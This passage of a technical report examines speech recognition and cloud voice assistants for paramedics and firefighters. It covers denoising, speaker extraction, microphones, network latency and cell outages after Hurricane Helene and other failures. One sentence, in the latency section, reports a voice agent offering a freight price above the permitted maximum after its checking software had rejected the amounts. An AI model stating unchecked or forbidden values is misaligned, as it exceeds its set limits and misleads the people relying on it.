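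No single setting suits every place either. On a second set of recordings with echoes, the best setting lowered Whisper's WER by only 0.05 points, and full strength raised it by 1.8 points. Huo and colleagues chose the best settings using the test recordings themselves, so a service should expect somewhat smaller gains. They recommend choosing α on a small set of transcribed recordings, and doing so again whenever the recogniser, the denoiser or the surroundings change.

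A related method keeps the denoiser at full strength and adds some of the noisy audio back. *How Bad Are Artifacts?* (2022) introduced it as a way to help recognisers:

mixed audio = ω × original + (1 − ω) × denoised

A denoiser leaves some noise behind and adds distortions of its own, called artifacts. Mixing the original audio back into the denoised audio restores some noise and some of the lost speech but creates no new artifacts, so artifacts make up a smaller share of the result. This helps because artifacts harm recognition more than leftover noise does, according to *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024). In the paper's test with one speaker, a roughly equal mix gave a lower word error rate (WER) than either the original or the denoised audio alone.

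In *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested mixing on 1,320 real recordings from buses, cafes, pedestrian areas and street junctions. They set ω from the recogniser's confidence scores, giving more weight to the version with the higher score.

| Recogniser | Original | Denoised | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 6.48% | 15.75% | 5.86% |
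| Parakeet | 6.22% | 14.72% | 5.55% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 42.24% | 30.91% | 24.03% |

For the two strong recognisers, denoising alone increased errors, but mixing the denoised audio with the original made them slightly more accurate than they were on the original alone. wav2vec 2.0 improved far more. With a weaker denoiser, Whisper's word error rate was 29.65% on the denoised audio and 6.60% on the mix, and even the mix was slightly worse than the original. The recogniser must also process each recording three times (original, denoised and mixed), which adds delay during a live call.

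*Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra passes by training a small network to choose ω. On real recordings from the same collection, the system cut WER from 35.03% to 26.07% for Whisper's smallest model, but only from 6.69% to 6.24% for the large model. Denoising is therefore most useful on a device that can't run a large recogniser. The network currently needs the whole recording before it can choose ω, so it suits short radio messages better than live captions.

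### Following one voice

Denoisers are built to keep speech, so they may also keep a bystander's shouting. Target-speaker extraction is meant to keep only one person's voice, usually by comparing the audio with an earlier recording of that person. An ambulance crew could record samples at the start of a shift, but an emergency caller couldn't record one in advance.

Extraction can fail without any audible sign. *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026), a review, describes "target confusion", in which the output is clean speech from the wrong person. A paramedic's record could then contain a bystander's words, with no noise in the audio to suggest a mistake. Using the wake word, the phrase that activates a voice assistant, as the voice sample avoids having to record one in advance. *Enroll-on-Wakeup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in real noisy conversations and found that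 current extraction models performed worse, because a wake word is short and already noisy.

Mei, Xu and Long (2026), in *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition*, compared several approaches on 1,838 recordings of smart-home commands at SNRs from −5 to 5 dB, with up to two people talking at once. Qwen3-ASR, a current recogniser, got 32.21% of the characters wrong when used directly. The error rate rose to 73.99% when separate software extracted the speaker's voice first. The researchers' own model does both jobs together. It receives the wake word as text, finds where someone says it, and transcribes only what that voice says next. Its error rate was 16.15%.

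That model also rejected 91.56% of the commands from people who hadn't said the wake word, whereas Qwen3-ASR transcribed all of them, but it rejected 9.46% of the genuine commands too. A missed command to a lamp is a small annoyance, but a trapped firefighter would need some signal that the system had rejected the request. Mei and colleagues trained their model specifically for this task and used the others without adapting them, which accounts for part of their model's lead.

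Voice samples work better when combined with words the speaker is known to have said. *Unified Target-Speaker ASR with Text and Enrollment Speech Cues* (Mei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that transcribed a chosen speaker from mixtures of two voices without other noise. The model's character error rate was 29.06% with a voice sample, 17.32% with five characters of known speech, and 8.80% with both. A crew could supply both by starting each entry with a fixed phrase. Recording equipment also affects accuracy. A simpler system that relied on voice samples got 17.0% of characters wrong on iPhone recordings and 21.7% on Android recordings of the same speech. A breathing mask changes a voice more than a different phone does, so firefighters might need a second sample recorded through the mask.

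### Training on rescue speech

Developers can train the recogniser on noisy speech instead of cleaning the audio. The main public collection for rescue work is *RescueSpeech* (Sagar, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2023). It contains 1.6 hours of German speech, in 2,412 sentences averaging 2.4 seconds, from exercises in which real firefighters worked with rescue robots. The firefighters spoke into microphones and radios in a typical radio style. Only about 62 minutes of the speech are for training. The researchers also made noisy copies at SNRs from −5 to 15 dB, adding echoes and one of five noises: sirens, breathing, engines, helicopters or radio static.

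They compared several ways of using this material. The table gives the WER on the noisy test recordings. In the first column, the recognisers had no training on rescue speech. In the fourth, a separately trained denoiser cleaned the audio for a recogniser trained on the clean sentences. In the last, they trained the denoiser and recogniser together, using the recogniser's errors to adjust both.

| Recogniser | No rescue training | Clean sentences | Clean and noisy sentences | Separate denoiser | Joint training |
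|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRDNN | 81.14% | 60.10% | 58.95% | 54.98% | 54.55% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 76.98% | 62.60% | 57.98% | 50.68% | 49.24% |
| WavLM | 73.84% | 58.28% | 52.75% | 48.24% | 46.04% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 50.85% | 46.70% | 45.84% | 48.04% | 45.29% |

The separate denoiser cut the WER of the three weaker recognisers by 5 to 12 points compared with training on clean sentences alone, but it made Whisper slightly worse. Joint training removed that harm, but Whisper was still only about half a point better than when trained on noisy sentences, a small improvement for adding a second neural network. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) gets a similar benefit without retraining the recogniser, by using Whisper's word scores to guide the denoiser as it cleans the audio. It also reports a lower WER, but for a small Whisper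 model, and small models usually benefit most.

Noise was only part of the difficulty. Even after training on the firefighters' sentences without added noise, Whisper had a WER of 23.14% on sentences of that kind, because fast, clipped radio talk is hard for it in any conditions.

The version of Whisper that came last in the German ambulance test was trained on this corpus. Moser and colleagues attribute this result to the recordings being too few and too similar. Adding noise turned an hour of speech into about seven hours, but the copies contain the same words, voices and dialects. By contrast, recapp, which came first, was trained on thousands of hours of speech covering many dialects.

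That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The RescueSpeech version did far worse than ordinary Whisper models with no rescue training, so it seems to have lost abilities as well as failing to gain them, which can happen when a neural network is trained on a narrow set of examples. The test material, medical dialogues of about ten minutes each, also differed greatly from the two-second radio messages the model had learned from. In Chicago, training on 33 hours of police radio halved a recogniser's errors, and most of the gain carried over to parts of the city that were not in the training data. But those tests used the same kind of speech as the training. A fire service with a few hours of its own recordings can reasonably expect better results on similar traffic, provided it checks that the recogniser hasn't become worse at everything else.

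Developers can work around the shortage with synthetic speech. Mei and colleagues generated about 98,000 of the 101,000 hours they used in the middle stages of training, then mixed in other voices and noise as the model learned. This method can produce drug names and street names in thousands of voices, but it can't easily reproduce the breathlessness and panic of real calls because developers have few recordings to imitate.

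### Microphones closer to the voice

A better microphone position reduces the noise in the recording, so software has less to remove. Moving a microphone from the chest to just in front of the lips gains 20 dB, which is as large as the whole range of the German ambulance test. None of the denoisers above helped a strong recogniser nearly as much.

Firefighters in masks can't put a microphone at their lips. The International Association of Fire Chiefs used to recommend holding the radio microphone an inch (2.5 centimetres) from the mask's voice port, the position used in the 2008 radio tests. It later advised placing the microphone against the port, according to PSCR's *Public Safety Audio Quality*, a page from a US government research programme on emergency communications. The new position costs nothing and should let in less noise, though the mask still muffles the voice.

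Bone-conduction microphones pick up vibrations from the skull, before a mask can muffle the speech, and respond little to noise in the air. *Bone Conduction Systems for Full-Face Respirators* describes a test of three communication systems with 16 people wearing a US military mask. The test measured how well human listeners understood words over the radio, so it doesn't give an error rate for software. Bone and tissue weaken high frequencies, including much of the "s" sound. A recogniser trained on ordinary recordings would probably need extra training on this duller sound.

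Where nobody can wear a microphone, as in the back of an ambulance, several microphones can work together as an array. Speech reaches each one at a slightly different time. The software shifts the recordings so that the speech lines up and then adds them, which strengthens the speech more than the noise. If the noise at each microphone is independent, the gain is:

gain in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (number of microphones)

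Four microphones thus give up to 6 dB. In the German ambulance test, going from −2 dB to 3 dB cut WER by about 13 points, so a gain of that size would matter most in the loudest scenes. Arrays often fall short of the formula because noise from a single source reaches all the microphones, and echoes bring the speech in from several directions. Mixing can help here too. *Overlap-Adaptive Hybrid Speaker Diarization and ASR-Aware Observation Addition for MISP 2025 Challenge* (2025) combines an array's output with the noisy original and a second cleaned version, because separation had left artifacts. Chondhekar and colleagues suggest testing arrays next in hospitals.

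### Fewer words to choose from

Limiting the system to a small set of commands also makes recognition easier. A dictation system has to choose among tens of thousands of words at every moment, while a system with 20 fixed commands only has to find the best match among those 20. Designers can choose commands that differ in their vowels and length, which noise obscures less than consonants. The NATO alphabet applies the same principle by replacing "B" and "D" with "bravo" and "delta", which are much harder to confuse.

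A restricted vocabulary fails when someone says something outside it. A system that must pick one of its 20 commands will turn a cry for help into whichever command sounds closest. It therefore needs a "none of these" option, like the one in the model by Mei and colleagues, although this option will sometimes lead it to reject a real command. A crew could use fixed commands to record times and vital signs, but recording a patient's account of what happened requires open dictation.

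Lists of expected terms are a compromise. The recogniser can still write any word, but the software raises the score of words on the list:

score = log P(text | audio) + λ × (number of listed terms in the text)

The setting λ controls how much weight the list gets. Suppose the audio is unclear and the recogniser scores "Klonopin" as four times as likely as "clonidine". If only clonidine is on the list and λ makes listed words ten times as likely, clonidine becomes 2.5 times as likely as Klonopin. That corrects the error from the child emergency simulations. But if the paramedic said "Klonopin" and the audio is equally unclear, the same list produces the wrong drug name, and the error looks normal. Putting both drugs on the list removes the advantage, so the choice depends on the audio.

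Short word lists chosen for the situation are safer than long permanent ones. A dispatch centre could load only the streets near the caller's phone, and an ambulance only the drugs it carries. It is unclear how much this would help in emergencies. Janak and colleagues left Google's vocabulary options switched off in their radio test, and Moser and colleagues didn't compare recognisers with and without a list of drug names.

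### DAISI, a prototype for fire crews

The US Department of Homeland Security and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory combined several of these remedies in the Direct Artificial Intelligence System Interface (DAISI). The department chose it from several prototypes after a call for proposals in April 2018. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS-JHU speech recognition tech enables hands-free communication for first responders* (2021) describes DAISI as a voice assistant with noise filtering and recognition models developed for firefighters. On the way to a fire, crews can control the map and ask for another route by voice. At the scene, they can ask for the nearest hydrant, calculate pressure loss in a hose, look up a hazardous material, dictate log entries or send a mayday. Most of these requests have predictable wording, which makes them easier to recognise than free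 speech.

Fire crews in Howard County, Maryland, tried the prototype over three years and checked more than 80 requirements. The developers aimed to keep the WER below 15%, which they called the industry standard. A WER just under 15% would still mean about one error in every seven words. The announcement gives neither a measured rate nor the noise level at which the target applies, and no measured rate appears to be public. In June 2021 the team expected a commercial version within a couple of years. It had not finished evaluating the noise-cancelling hardware, including how to fit a microphone to a breathing mask without breaking the seal that keeps out smoke.

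## What a cloud voice assistant needs from the network

A cloud assistant can't process even a clear recording until it reaches the provider's servers. Some experimental voice assistants for ambulance crews send speech to services such as Google's. Jin and colleagues point out that these services need a stable connection, which disaster areas often lack. If a paramedic asks such an assistant for a child's dose of adrenaline, a fault in any of the connections or servers involved can delay or stop the answer.

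### From the wake word to the spoken reply

Amazon's Alexa processes requests in the cloud. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, an Echo smart speaker detects the wake word on the device by matching sound patterns, and only then streams audio to Amazon's servers. The servers check for the wake word again and end the stream if they don't find it. Otherwise they transcribe the request and prepare a response, sometimes using a "skill", a service from another developer. An emergency assistant might use a button instead of a wake word, but the later steps would be similar.

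| Step | What must be reachable | What the user typically notices if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | Nothing outside the device | – |
| Audio upload | Wi-Fi or a cell tower, the backhaul and the provider's servers | An error message, or a light and then silence |
| Sign-in | The provider's account servers, unless the device has a valid pass from earlier | A request to sign in again, or a general error |
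| Recognition | The speech servers | No transcript, or a request to repeat |
| Language model | The model's servers | A correct transcript but no answer |
| Lookups | Each outside service, such as a drug database | A partial answer, or one without the latest data |
| Spoken reply | The speech synthesis servers and the connection back | Silence, or a reply that breaks off |

An Echo's light turns blue when the device starts recording a request to send to the cloud, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. So a blue light doesn't prove that the audio has arrived.

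A fault late in the chain can be more dangerous than one at the start. If a paramedic dictates "adrenaline given" and the connection fails just before the reply, the entry may already be in the record. The paramedic, hearing no reply, may dictate the entry again, and the record will then show two doses.

Slow lookups carry a different risk because some assistants start talking before the result arrives. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that negotiate freight prices. GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly, began speaking before it had the result in 65% of the responses that needed a price or compensation check. Often it said only a filler such as "let me check". But in one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above the permitted maximum,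 after the checking software had rejected the amounts it tried. An assistant with a slow connection to a drug database could similarly state an unchecked dose.

### Slow uploads, jitter and lost packets

A device can detect at once that it has no Wi-Fi or mobile signal. An Echo then responds, "Sorry, I didn't get that. The internet isn't reachable," according to SlashGear's *Can Amazon Alexa Devices Work Without Wi-Fi?* A break further along the connection, such as in the backhaul, is harder to detect because the phone still shows signal bars. The software can detect it only when no response arrives.

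When a connection is only partly lost, some data still gets through, and speech needs little capacity. An example configuration in *The Model in the Middle* (Liu, Li and Qiu, 2026) sets a default of 24,000 bits a second, so a three-second question takes 72,000 bits. If the phone can upload only 12,000 bits a second, sending the question takes six seconds, and the last word arrives at least three seconds after the paramedic says it. Software that discards audio to catch up avoids this delay but cuts words out of the question.

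Video needs far more capacity than audio, and mobile networks provide less for uploads than for downloads. In *Artic*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured a phone's 5G upload speed as its user walked into a lift. It fell from 5 million bits a second, the limit set for the test, to 1.23 million within 1.5 seconds. When they replayed this drop to a video assistant, the software took about 1.2 seconds to reduce the video's data rate. Meanwhile, data queued up and the delay reached 1.4 seconds. The remaining capacity was about 50 times what Liu and colleagues' audio setting needs, so a voice-only assistant could probably have kept working normally. An emergency assistant with a camera should therefore reduce the data rate of its video before that of its audio.

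Some apps save bandwidth by running voice activity detection (VAD) on the device and uploading only the audio it classifies as speech. This can remove words even when the network is working. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, filtering with VAD raised Whisper's word error rate on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%.

Jitter is variation in how long packets take to arrive. It matters most for the reply, which the device plays in chunks as they come in. Liu and colleagues give the latest time at which the second chunk can arrive without leaving a gap:

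deadline = t₀ + b₀ + d₀

Here t₀ is the time the first chunk arrives, b₀ is how long the device waits before playing it, and d₀ is the chunk's length. If the first chunk lasts one second and the device waits 0.2 seconds, the second must arrive within 1.2 seconds of the first. If it takes 1.5 seconds, the listener hears 0.3 seconds of silence in the middle of the dose instructions. A longer initial wait prevents such gaps but delays every reply.

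Packet loss can delay audio or leave gaps in it, depending on the type of connection. A WebSocket, a common link between an app and a server, resends lost packets and holds back everything after them until they arrive. WebRTC, a common system for live calls, usually skips audio that would arrive too late. A gap over the first half of "milligram" could turn "one milligram" into "one gram", a thousand times the intended dose. In *Error-Resilient Semantic Communication for Speech Transmission over Packet-Loss Networks* (2025), speech quality fell rapidly as losses rose when the receiver filled the gaps with silence.

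There is less evidence on how lost packets affect recognition. In *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) recorded customer-service dialogues in the Ethiopian language Amharic and made them sound like very poor 2G phone calls. The best recogniser's word error rate rose from 23% to 79%. Each altered recording had one to three gaps of 50 to 200 milliseconds, so at most 0.6 seconds was missing from recordings that averaged about seven seconds. The researchers also narrowed the frequency range and added distortion, heavy noise and mains hum, which probably caused most of the errors.

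Liu and colleagues used a demonstration of MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model that accepts speech and images, to measure how the network affects interruptions. In their example, a user interrupts an answer to ask a new question about an image.

| Capacity (million bits a second) | Round-trip time | Jitter | Time to respond to the interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 ms | 0 ms | 0.54 s |
| 10 | 40 ms | 5 ms | 0.69 s |
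| 5 | 80 ms | 10 ms | 1.20 s |
| 2.5 | 160 ms | 20 ms | 5.04 s |

The round trip took only 0.14 seconds longer on the worst link than on the best, but the response took 4.5 seconds longer. Data was probably queuing, and images would have made the queue longer. A paramedic who interrupts to correct a child's weight could hear five more seconds of advice based on the wrong weight.

In a second test, the first response took 1.77 seconds on a good link and 5.41 seconds on a poor one. Liu and colleagues' software, which adjusts the transmission, the model's schedule and the playback together, kept the response time between 1.39 and 1.88 seconds. These are early results from one model, and the network settings didn't include packet loss. Still, they suggest that better software can prevent much of the delay on a poor link.

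### How long assistants take on a good connection

Popoca Moran and colleagues played the same recorded lines to three assistants in 77 calls each. They timed the wait a caller would hear between the end of their speech and the start of the answer. Pipecat and LiveKit are software frameworks that connect a separate recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
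|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 2.62 s | 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
| Median without a lookup | 1.81 s | 2.11 s | 2.15 s |
| Median with a lookup | 2.81 s | 3.23 s | 3.07 s |
| Slowest 5% took more than | 4.55 s | 4.63 s | 4.81 s |

These calls didn't pass through a telephone network, which would have added more delay. Recognition hardly lengthened the wait in Pipecat and LiveKit, because the transcript was almost always ready before the software detected that the caller had finished. A faster recogniser would therefore make little difference, but avoiding a lookup would save about a second.

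In a test by Popoca Moran and colleagues, GPT-Live had a nearly constant delay of about 1.4 seconds between the caller's computer and the model. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar delay of about 1.5 seconds in *InteractionBench* and attributed it to the network, including their relay server. But in Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, a round trip to OpenAI's entry server took only about 0.04 seconds, so most of the 1.4-second delay probably arose inside OpenAI's service and would remain even with a stronger mobile signal.

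Suppliers' figures can leave out such delays. OpenAI advertises a response time of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, which matches the model's timestamps but is only a third of the time the caller waited. Built-in timers also gave figures that were too low, by 9% for Pipecat and 22% for LiveKit. An emergency service should therefore time the replies on its own devices and networks.

Requests that involve actions can take longer. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) reports that Gemini Live took 4.25 seconds to complete a task, GPT-Realtime 6.89 seconds, and a chain of Whisper, a language model and a speech synthesiser 10.12 seconds. The tasks differed from the freight negotiations, so these times aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

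### Why a slow link can be worse than a dead one

When a device reports immediately that it has no connection, the paramedic can look up the dose elsewhere or radio a doctor. On a slow link, the software may have no error to report, so the paramedic hears nothing and doesn't know whether an answer is coming. In four of GPT-Realtime's conversations, the test program used by He and colleagues reached its 14-second limit without receiving a reply. They don't give the cause, which may not have been the network, but a user would have heard the same silence.

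A timeout limits how long software waits before it gives up. If an assistant makes three attempts with a ten-second timeout, the user can wait 30 seconds for an error message. But a very short timeout discards good answers. With a three-second limit, LiveKit would have lost more than half of its answers in the freight test, even on a good connection. A limit of 4.5 seconds would still have lost about one in twenty.

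Designers can avoid much of this conflict by checking each step separately. The server could confirm within a second that audio is arriving, long before the answer is due. If no confirmation came, the device could warn the user or switch to a local system. The warning has to come from the device, because a cloud service can't send one over a failed connection.

Delay also makes people and assistants more likely to talk over each other. When Popoca Moran and colleagues played short remarks such as "ok" while the assistants were speaking, Pipecat recorded a false agreement after an "ok" in 3 of 15 calls, LiveKit in 2 of 15, and GPT-Live in none. An assistant that asks a paramedic to confirm a dose could make the same mistake, especially if a late "okay" was meant for an earlier question.

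### How small failures add up

A request succeeds only if every part of the chain works. If the parts fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of their availabilities. The figures here are illustrative:

0.99 (cell service) × 0.995 (backhaul) × 0.999 (provider) × 0.999 (sign-in) ≈ 0.983

The assistant is therefore unavailable about 1.7% of the time, or 148 hours a year, although no single part is down for more than 88 hours. If the availability of cell service falls to 0.30 in a disaster, the assistant's availability also falls to about 0.30, and even a provider that never failed would barely raise it.

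Failures in a real network aren't independent. A flood can cut the power to a cell tower and damage its backhaul cable, and one data centre fault can stop recognition and sign-in together. The correct calculation uses the chance that each part works given that the earlier parts do:

P(all work) = P(cell) × P(backhaul | cell) × P(provider | cell, backhaul) × …

If the backhaul worked only half the time at towers that were still running, the disaster figure would fall from 0.30 to about 0.15. Jin and colleagues describe this kind of failure in New York, where flooding from Hurricane Sandy cut the backhaul to towers that still provided a signal.

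Dependence between the four failures can't add much to the year's total downtime. The chain would be down for 149 hours if they never overlapped and 88 if they overlapped completely. But dependence can concentrate those hours in a disaster. An average of 148 hours a year could mean 24 minutes a day or six days in a row after a storm, when the ambulance service needs the assistant most. The calculation also counts a very slow connection as working. A more useful definition of availability would require a correct answer within a set time.

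### What an Echo can do offline

*Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) describes Alexa's voice recognition as unusable during a network outage, but some Echos have had limited offline commands. According to an archived Amazon page quoted in the forum thread *Local Voice Control*, offline users of models with a built-in smart home hub could control lights and plugs connected directly to the Echo, ask for the time or date, change the volume and cancel existing alarms. That page may be out of date, but Amazon's *Other Local Connectivity Protocol Options for Smart Home Devices* also describes local connections that let Alexa control devices during internet outages.

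Other Echos can do less. An offline Echo Dot still sounds alarms set earlier, but the user has to press a button to stop them, according to BGR's *Can You Use An Amazon Echo Dot Without Internet?* None of these documented functions would help a paramedic look up a dose.

On 28 March 2025, Amazon ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an Echo setting that kept most audio on the device but was not an offline mode. In an email quoted in Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings* (2025), Amazon attributed the decision to new generative AI features that rely on its cloud. The Washington Times (2025) reported that only the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15 had the setting. Amazon moved people who used it to "Don't save recordings", which sends the audio to the cloud and deletes it after processing. Amazon still keeps the text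 transcripts for 30 days after the user's last interaction in a given chat.

The old setting was a privacy option and didn't make Alexa work offline. The Echo turned speech into text, but Amazon's servers still had to handle the request. According to Amazon's description in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, calls, messages and emergency features still sent audio to the cloud. The setting did reduce how much the device had to upload. The adrenaline order's 46 characters take about 46 bytes as text, while three seconds of speech at 24,000 bits a second takes 9,000 bytes. On a very slow link, a device that recognises speech locally and sends only the text could get a request through much sooner.

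## How disasters and provider faults cut the connection

Sending text instead of audio helps on a slow link, but not when the cell tower has no power. Storms mostly break the connection near the scene, by cutting power and cables. Large failures at mobile carriers and cloud providers more often come from software, and they can happen in good weather while a paramedic's phone shows a full signal.

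### Power and cables after Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene reached Florida on 26 September 2024 and then flooded the mountains of western North Carolina. Two days after landfall, 4,562 cell sites (towers or rooftops with mobile antennas) were out of service across the Southeast, according to figures from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in Wireless Estimator's *Southeast is still reeling from Helene’s impact* (2024).

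The FCC's *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Hurricane Helene* (2024) lists the causes carriers reported for 1 October, five days after landfall. The table leaves out the one Florida county still in the report.

| State | Sites out | Share out | No power | No link to the network | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 707 of 1,452 | 48.7% | 338 | 303 | 3 |
| Georgia | 519 of 2,372 | 21.9% | 297 | 172 | 9 |
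| Tennessee | 83 of 669 | 12.4% | 21 | 60 | 0 |
| South Carolina | 534 of 7,511 | 7.1% | 416 | 76 | 8 |
| Virginia | 35 of 1,004 | 3.5% | 20 | 13 | 0 |

The storm itself damaged very few of these sites. Most had lost mains power or their backhaul, the link to the rest of the network. When mains power fails, a site runs on batteries, which typically last a few hours, or on a generator, which needs fuel deliveries. In North Carolina, another 102 sites were running on backup power and could have failed next.

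The main cause of site failures differed by state. In South Carolina, 78% of the failed sites had no power, while in Tennessee 72% had no backhaul. Larger batteries would have helped many of the South Carolina sites but few of those in Tennessee.

The main cause of the outages also changed over time. On Monday 30 September, 784 of North Carolina's cell sites were out, most of them without power, according to Inside Towers' *Carolinas Are Most Impacted Cell Sites Due to Helene*. Later, when 209 were still out, most had backhaul faults and only a third had no power, according to Inside Towers' *Only NC, TN Remain in FCC DIRS Report for Helene*. Repairing one power line can bring back many towers at once, but crews have to find and mend each break in a fibre cable.

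Outages in some counties were worse than the state average. On 1 October, 20 of the 22 cell sites in Yancey County were out, as were 18 of the 20 in neighbouring Mitchell County. That left 9% of Yancey's sites working, compared with the 30% used in the earlier illustration of an assistant's availability in a disaster. A week after the storm, many counties had their sites working again, but outages persisted in others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restoration of Cell Phone Services*.

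These counts are only a rough guide to whether a phone works. The FCC warns that neighbouring sites often overlap and that carriers can raise the power of working sites or let customers use a rival's network. But a site counts as working even if it is too crowded to carry a call. The overall figure in the 1 October report is also doubtful, because it puts 21.7% of all sites out of service while the report's state totals add up to 14.5%.

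### Typhoons on Guam

When Super Typhoon Sinlaku struck Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands in April 2026, nearly all the sites that failed had lost power. The FCC's *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Super Typhoon Sinlaku* (2026) lists 238 of 439 sites as out of service on 16 April, 236 of them for lack of power and none for lack of backhaul. On Guam, 170 of the 344 sites had lost power and 173 were running on backup power, leaving one on mains power.

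Recovery was faster than in North Carolina. According to the FCC, the share of sites out of service fell to 46.3% a day later and to 13.4% by 20 April. But the share again varied widely between islands, and the FCC still listed 29 of Saipan's 75 sites and 6 of Tinian's 9 as out that day.

Super Typhoon Bavi hit Guam in July 2026. On the second day of recovery, the local operator GTA (2026) reported that its core network was fully operational and that other services would return as the power company restored electricity. Some customers also had damaged lines that needed repairs on site.

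Many storms knock out few cell sites. During a winter storm in January 2026, fewer than 1.7% of the cell sites in the affected area were out, according to the FCC. An emergency service can't base its plans on an average storm, because rare severe storms cause most of the lost connections.

### Emergency calls during Helene

North Carolina kept answering 911 calls by rerouting them. On 1 October, other centres were taking calls for eight of the state's 911 centres, including Yancey County's, whose calls arrived without automatic information about the caller's location.

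The North Carolina 911 Board's *Hurricane Helene, September 2024 After Action Report* (2025) concludes that no 911 call went unanswered "as long as the caller could get a dial tone". This leaves out the people the storm hit hardest, who could not get one. Wireless Estimator reports that Mitchell County described mobile service for calling 911 as "basically nonexistent" and told residents to go to their local volunteer fire station for help. The Board was assessing its own work when it found nothing to improve in how its network delivered calls. That finding may still be fair, since the Board runs the network that connects 911 centres and does not control the mobile towers.

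Passing the details back to local crews was harder. Many centres tried the statewide radio system, which was at times so crowded that it was almost unusable. Staff turned to shared data platforms, chat software, a state criminal records system and mobile phones where those worked.

Rerouting calls could also make speech recognition less accurate, although the Board's report doesn't mention speech recognition. A centre on the other side of the state probably has no list of Yancey County's street names in its recogniser, and the software can't select the right list automatically without the caller's location. A recogniser that logs radio traffic would also make more errors when several people transmit at once, as they did on the crowded state system.

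The Board has since been adding a second, wireless link to each centre. It had installed 49 by August 2025 and planned to finish by the end of that year. The link runs over FirstNet, the US mobile network for emergency services, which AT&T operates. It keeps a centre connected if the centre's own cable breaks, but only while a nearby tower has power and a working connection to the rest of the network.

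### What priority, portable cells and satellites restore

Congestion can block a connection even when every tower works. All the phones near a tower share its capacity, and a disaster makes many people call, message and send video at once. FirstNet gives responders priority and can move other users off a crowded tower. This can let a responder's voice assistant answer normally instead of after a long delay, but it doesn't help when the tower is out of service.

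| Remedy | Problem it solves | What it still needs | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority on the network | Congestion | A working tower with backhaul | At once |
| Generator | Lost mains power | Fuel and backhaul | At once if already installed, otherwise when a crew arrives |
| Portable cell | A dead tower | Power and backhaul | When a crew can reach the area |
| Satellite dish at a tower | Cut fibre | Power and a clear view of the sky | When a crew can reach the tower |
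| Satellite link straight to phones | No tower in range | A suitable phone outdoors, and permission to operate | At once if already authorised |

Carriers used several of these after Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida two weeks after Helene. AT&T answered more than 30 requests for portable FirstNet equipment and flew drones that act as cell sites, according to RCR Wireless. Its count doesn't include how long the responders waited. T-Mobile deployed or refuelled more than 600 generators and was considering portable satellite dishes for sites where fibre repairs would take longer.

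Satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones need no crew on the ground. The FCC gave SpaceX temporary permission to offer this service on Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands on 16 April 2026, three days after the agency began collecting outage reports for Sinlaku. Each satellite spreads a small capacity over a large area, so these links suit text messages better than continuous audio.

There is little public data on how well responders' own connections survive. The Helene and Sinlaku reports don't separate emergency users from the public. In May 2026 the FCC (2026) required operators of public safety networks to report the state of their equipment and the effect on their users during disasters, so evidence from later storms should be better.

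### Carrier failures at Verizon and Optus

On 14 January 2026, a software problem at Verizon cut off mobile customers across the United States for about ten hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes the outage and reports that it affected millions.

Many Verizon phones showed "SOS", meaning they could place emergency calls over another carrier's network but couldn't use it for ordinary calls or data. A paramedic with such a phone might still have reached 911, but a cloud assistant on it wouldn't have worked without Wi-Fi. Officials in Washington, D.C. advised people who couldn't reach 911 from a Verizon phone to use another carrier's phone or a landline. That advice was a precaution and doesn't show how many emergency calls failed.

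During the Optus failure in Australia on 18 September 2025, ordinary calls went through, but many calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, did not. A botched firewall upgrade caused the failure, which affected callers mainly in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory for at least 13 hours. Kerry Schott, who led the independent review that Optus commissioned, counted 455 emergency calls that failed. Authorities linked the failure to at least two deaths.

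A phone normally searches for another carrier when its own has no service. The Optus towers were still broadcasting a normal signal, so many phones stayed on the Optus network and their emergency calls failed there. Optus's monitoring didn't alert its staff, and the company learned of the problem from people who contacted it. A partial failure can therefore do more harm than a complete one, for much the same reason that a slow connection can be worse for a voice assistant than no connection.

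Private networks also fail. On 13 November 2026, a router fault at a Federal Aviation Administration site in Arkansas disrupted aircraft communications and radar data (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The nationwide ground stop lasted over four hours, the longest in 25 years (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). An emergency service that moves its speech software off the public internet still needs a backup connection.

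### AWS, Google and Cloudflare

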